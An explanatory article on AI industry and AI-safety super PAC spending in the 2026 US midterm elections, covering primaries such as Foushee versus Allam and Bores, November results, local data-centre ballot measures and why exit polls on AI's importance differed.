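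Brad Carson, who campaigned against the Great American AI Act, runs Public First, the network that set out to counter Leading the Future. It also has two arms, Jobs and Democracy for Democrats and Defending Our Values for Republicans. Anthropic gave $40 million to its nonprofit, by Gage's count. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic has given the nonprofit money on condition that it not be spent on elections, and that Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, gave the network $1 million of his own money. A gift with that condition can still help campaigns if it pays for the nonprofit's other work and frees the rest of its money for elections.

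Both networks back candidates from both parties. Curi (2026) found in *Three questions that will define AI's political power* that their television and digital ads largely avoided AI.

The two populist groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, made AI the subject of their ads. Guardrails Alliance, which gets money from AI industry employees and from unions of teachers and professors, told reporters that it wanted to make AI money "politically toxic". Its October campaign targeted Democrats and Republicans in competitive districts, according to *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* (Curi, 2026). Tomorrow Together is a Democratic group led by Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, and Karthik Ganapathy.

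### How much they spent

Published totals range from about $50 million to $250 million, mostly because they cover different groups and dates. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) gives the largest total, which includes the cryptocurrency industry's super PACs. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) uses an AI-only figure from White's tracker, while Gage uses a separate tracker run by Transformer.

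| Total | What it covers | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $250 million | AI and crypto super PACs, primaries and general election | White |
| $79 million | AI super PACs in 68 House and Senate races, primaries and general election | Stan |
| $72.3 million | AI-focused super PACs, primaries and general election, as of November 6 | Gage |
| $50.7 million | Leading the Future and Public First, primaries only | Sledge |

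The first two figures are consistent, because White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, puts crypto's share at $170 million, which leaves about $80 million for AI. The gap between $79 million and $72.3 million is harder to explain, but the two trackers may count different groups as AI groups. Both figures may also be too low, because super PACs had until December 3 to file their post-election reports.

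None of the totals can include Elon Musk's donations, which came to more than $400 million, according to Curi. He had many political interests besides AI, so adding his money would make the totals less informative.

In Gage's figures, the safety and populist groups spent $44.4 million and the industry side spent $27.9 million. The industry total is surprisingly low, since Dayen (2026) reported in February that Leading the Future had raised $125 million. By November it had a little over $20 million left, so more than $70 million doesn't appear as spending on candidates. Some of the $125 million may have been pledges, and some probably paid for staff and ads about policy. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) says that the network routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, a practice that a watchdog group alleges broke disclosure rules.

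Leading the Future spent only about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Sledge calculated in late October that contested general-election races had received just 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told him that the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". Claypool is a longtime critic of corporate election money, but OpenAI's Sam Altman also admitted that month that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

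### Nida Allam and the Anthropic-backed PAC

The first big test came on March 3 in North Carolina's heavily Democratic 4th District. Representative Valerie Foushee faced Nida Allam, a county commissioner who had Bernie Sanders's endorsement and supported his data center pause. Jobs and Democracy spent $1.3 million to $1.6 million to help Foushee, depending on the report. The group promised on its website to support "Democrats who put people before Big Tech".

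Allam treated the PAC as part of Big Tech. In a speech published in Nida for Congress' *Nida Allam Rallies With Apex Organizers to Say No to 'AI Tax'*, she blamed "oligarchs" for a developer's plan to build a data center in the town of Apex, called rising electricity prices "an AI tax on our power", and said the industry had entered the race to clean up its image. The US military had reportedly used Anthropic's model Claude in its strikes on Iran that weekend, so her last ad attacked Foushee for support from "the same AI corporation who powered Trump's attacks on Iran". The Intercept's *Nida Allam Concedes to Valerie Foushee With Razor-Thin Loss for Progressives* (2026) also did not distinguish safety money from industry money, and called Foushee's supporters "pro-AI groups".

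Foushee was one of three co-chairs of the House Democrats' commission on AI, and Public First was also running ads for another, Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey. An AI company was thus helping to pay for the campaigns of two of the three people leading the party's work on AI rules, which Dayen called "at least the suggestion of a conflict of interest". Foushee said contributions didn't influence her work, and after winning she listed AI regulation among her priorities.

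Foushee also campaigned against outside money. On her campaign website, she complained of "dark money" behind Allam, who had nearly $1 million in support from American Priorities, a PAC that opposes the pro-Israel lobby.

Allam lost by about 1,200 votes, or one percentage point. "The AI lobby just bought its first seat in Congress," she said in a statement quoted by NOTUS's *Rep. Valerie Foushee Defeats a Primary Challenge From the Left*. She may have been right, because almost anything could have decided so close a race, and the PAC spent about three times what Foushee had reported raising by mid-February. But Foushee had beaten her by a far larger margin in 2022, so Allam's attack on AI money may also have helped her catch up. Allam did well among people who voted in person in Wake County, where Apex is, while Foushee led in early and mail ballots. That pattern fits a late gain from Allam's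 closing message, but the war with Iran began that weekend and could have produced the gain on its own.

### Alex Bores and both networks

Alex Bores, a New York state assemblyman and co-author of the RAISE Act, ran in the June Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him. Fortune (2026) counted $19 million from all the super PACs that supported him on safety grounds, for a total of $27 million. Sledge's total is $21.3 million because he counted only the two big networks. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* put Public First's share at roughly $13 million, which fits Sledge's total better than Stan's estimate of $15 million does. By any of these counts, more AI money was spent for Bores than against him.

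Each side accused the other of working for the rich. Fortune (2026) reported that three of the five ads in one commercial break during a televised debate were about Bores. The first, paid for by venture capitalists through Leading the Future's Democratic arm, said corporate interests had "bought and sold" him. The second, from Bores's own well-funded supporters, used a robotic voice to mock an AI super PAC "funded by Trump's megadonors". The third called Bores a champion of the working class.

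In a statement to Newsday, Bores answered the charge that he was Anthropic's candidate: "This isn't one company versus another, this is one ideology versus another." He said teachers, tech workers and progressive activists had joined AI safety advocates on his side.

He finished second to Micah Lasher, who won 39 percent of the vote. In his victory speech, Lasher told the AI companies that he wouldn't take his cues "from either of you" on children, jobs or the environment.

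If Leading the Future wanted fewer AI rules, it got little for its $8 million, since Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act himself. The network never endorsed a rival to Bores. Gizmodo suggests that none of the leading candidates shared the network's views, and notes that one, Jack Schlossberg, had called the RAISE Act "watered down". The network may still have frightened legislators elsewhere who were considering a similar law. But Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which campaigns for AI regulation, said that Bores was polling in single digits before the attacks began. If so, the attacks may have made him a serious candidate by giving him a well-known adversary.

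Safety money drew the same anti-elite attack as industry money in both primaries. The attack hurt Bores less because Leading the Future was spending against him, and he could point to its donors whenever someone mentioned his own. Foushee had no such group attacking her. The main source of AI money in her race was an Anthropic-backed group that was spending to protect her, the incumbent, from a challenger who wanted to stop data centers. Christopher Cooper, a political scientist in North Carolina, told NOTUS that AI money was still less toxic among progressive Democrats than money from AIPAC, the main pro-Israel lobbying group.

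### Results in November

The table lists the candidates Gage names for each group, leaving out Leading the Future's winners in safe seats.

| Group | Democrats | Republicans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leading the Future (supported) | Won: Moskowitz | Lost: Graham, Flint, Buckhout |
| Public First (supported) | Won: Rutinel, Poindexter, Brooks, Wiener | Won: Ricketts. Lost: De La Cruz, Marques, Singer, Mealer |
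| Tomorrow Together (opposed) | None | Lost: Husted, Marshall, Ciscomani, Barrett, Van Orden, Bresnahan |
| Guardrails Alliance (opposed) | Lost: Gomez | Lost: Husted, Flint, Feely, Buckhout |

Gage says Leading the Future lost every competitive general-election race it entered, but that depends on which races are counted. Jared Moskowitz won a Florida seat that Gage doesn't class as safe. White says the network spent its $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina on her primary, which she won, and not on the general election. The populists' perfect record of 11 targets covers ten people, because both groups opposed Senator Jon Husted of Ohio.

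The network's most expensive defeat was in South Carolina, where the Democrat Annie Andrews won a Senate seat after calling her opponent, Darline Graham, "Data Center Darline". The network spent $3.2 million on Graham according to official filings, and up to $4.8 million according to press reports. White's figure of $4.1 million includes Graham's primary runoff.

Public First had hoped to build support in both parties, but most of the Republicans it backed lost, so it will have fewer Republican allies in Congress than it wanted. The winning Democrats it backed included Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, who sponsored AI legislation in Colorado.

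### What a wave does to a winning record

Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats and won a Senate race in Kansas for the first time since 1932, according to *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026). In a year like that, a candidate's party predicts the result very well. Using party alone to predict that every Democrat would win and every Republican would lose would have given the right result for 19 of the 21 people in the table. The exceptions are Pete Ricketts, the Nebraska senator, and Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat.

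The populist groups' record looks less impressive in this light. Nine of their ten targets were Republicans, and most were in races that Democrats had some hope of winning. Suppose each of the nine had a 95 percent chance of losing in this wave even if the groups had spent nothing. All nine would then lose 63 percent of the time (0.95 to the ninth power). If each had an 85 percent chance, all nine would still lose 23 percent of the time. The groups could easily have had a perfect record even if their ads did nothing.

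Groups also choose their races, so they can raise their success rates by backing favorites. According to White, crypto's main super PAC, Fairshake, won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite and 10 of the 18 that were competitive, which let its spokesman announce a success rate of about 92 percent. Leading the Future's wins in safe seats deserve the same skepticism, as does Public First's support for Wiener in San Francisco, where a Democrat was bound to win.

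Gomez's defeat is the best evidence for the populists, because a Democratic wave can't explain why a Democrat lost. It is only one race, though, and he may have had other problems. Ricketts's race is weaker evidence about Public First, because the group spent $263,000 on his primary, while Fairshake spent $13.5 million against his opponent in the general election.

A stronger test would check whether the targets lost more support than similar Republicans whom the groups left alone, which a list of winners and losers can't show.

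Candidates' ads are a better guide to what campaign professionals believed. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) found Democratic ads about holding technology companies accountable in 136 races for Congress or governor, compared with only two ads that mentioned Big Tech between 2020 and 2024. Tech Oversight wants Democrats to be tough on the industry, but it plausibly argues that campaigns usually test a message before spending heavily on it. Most of the ads linked technology companies to the cost of living or to corruption in Washington. One attacked Buckhout for having an AI super PAC's support, the kind of attack Guardrails Alliance had hoped for.

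A few candidates talked about AI itself. Abdul El-Sayed, who won Michigan's Senate race, called it the most important issue. He proposed a cabinet-level AI agency and a ban on superintelligence, and connected AI to jobs and prices. In Kansas, Alliance for a Better Future directed the anti-elite argument at politicians who would regulate AI, with an ad warning that those like Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez would do so "for their benefit". Its candidate, Senator Roger Marshall, lost, but the group spent only $81,000 on him, so his loss is weak evidence that the message failed.

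### Data centers on the ballot

Voters in ten states also decided 41 local measures on data centers, and the side opposing development won 40. Those wins comprised 27 approved measures that restricted or opposed data centers and 13 rejected proposals that would have helped build them (Mills 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement that would also have covered other kinds of development, so the result wasn't clearly a vote for data centers.

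About half the measures were in Ohio. Rogelberg counted 21 there in *Ohio already has 125 local data center moratoriums* (2026), while other reports mention 18 communities. Both numbers can be right, because one community can vote on several measures. The city of Wilmington alone asked voters to rezone four pieces of land, and about 80 percent rejected all four (The VW Independent, *Data centers go 0-for-21 on the ballot*, 2026). In the village of Perry, more than 87 percent backed an initiative that placed requirements on data centers accepting tax incentives.

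Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, said at a Newsweek event that Democratic and Republican areas hardly differed in these votes. This makes data centers the clearest case in 2026 of left-wing and right-wing voters acting together against the AI industry.

It is less clear that they were voting about AI. The ballots don't show why people voted as they did, but objectors with different motives would be satisfied by different changes. A homeowner worried about her power bill might accept a data center that paid for its own electricity. Someone worried about water might accept a different cooling system, and someone worried about noise or farmland might accept a site ten miles away. A voter who fears that AI could help somebody make a virus has no reason to accept any of these offers, because none of them would make the AI safer.

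Most of the reported objections belong to the first kind. Mills lists electricity bills, water and the environment. Perry's measure concerned tax incentives, and Wilmington's concerned land. In Foushee's district, a poll by Justice Democrats, a group that supported Allam, found that 63 percent of residents thought data centers hurt their community "by raising utility costs and harming the environment". Because the poll combined these two complaints in one answer, it can't show which mattered more, but neither is about AI safety.

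Some objections to data centers went beyond local complaints. Persily thought that wider anxiety about AI affected how people saw them. The Republican pollster Brent Buchanan heard people in focus groups call data centers "soulless" places where "nobody actually works", and some wondered if the buildings would be used to spy on them. These people connected data centers with technology companies' power and with lost jobs, but nobody in Buchanan's examples mentioned a catastrophe.

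The 41 places weren't a random sample of the country, since a town is more likely to hold a vote where a developer has proposed a project and neighbors have organized against it. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, warned against treating the results as a national mandate because some areas want the investment. The results may still slow AI down. Hashim quotes a Goldman Sachs warning that short-term bans could affect about 45 percent of planned growth in American data center capacity.

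### Fifty-six percent or one percent

In an NBC exit poll cited by Gage, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in how they voted. But Buchanan's firm, Cygnal, found after the election that AI was "literally the bottom option at one percent of what drove their vote".

The two polls almost certainly asked different kinds of question. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, note that corruption, the cost of living and the Iran war each scored higher than AI in the poll that put AI at 56 percent. Those four figures total more than 220 percent, so respondents must have been able to call several issues major. Buchanan's phrase "bottom option" suggests that Cygnal's respondents chose one reason from a list.

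The same 100 voters could produce both results. Only the AI figures in this example come from the polls:

| Issue | Call it a crucial or major factor | Choose it as the main reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of living | 80 | 50 |
| Corruption | 75 | 29 |
| Iran war | 65 | 20 |
| AI and data centers | 56 | 1 |

At least 55 of the 56 people who call AI a major factor choose something else when they can give only one reason. Their two answers are consistent because they care about AI but care more about another issue.

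Other differences probably widened the gap. NBC's figure combines two answers, "crucial" and "major", and covers data centers as well as AI, so a voter angry about a local construction project could give one of those answers without thinking about AI itself. A voter whose electricity bill had risen because of a data center might well have chosen the cost of living when asked for a single reason. People also tend to agree that an issue is important when a pollster asks about it directly, since saying no can feel irresponsible.

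The lower figure better indicates whether AI decided the election, although it may miss people who counted AI under prices or jobs. It also fits Hashim's judgment that AI didn't decide people's votes except in some local races and ballot measures. The higher figure is more useful to a candidate who wants to know how many voters might listen to a speech about AI.

Neither figure measures what those voters want done. Cygnal also asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, and respondents put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies. A legislator who votes for AI rules may therefore gain few voters, but probably won't lose many either.
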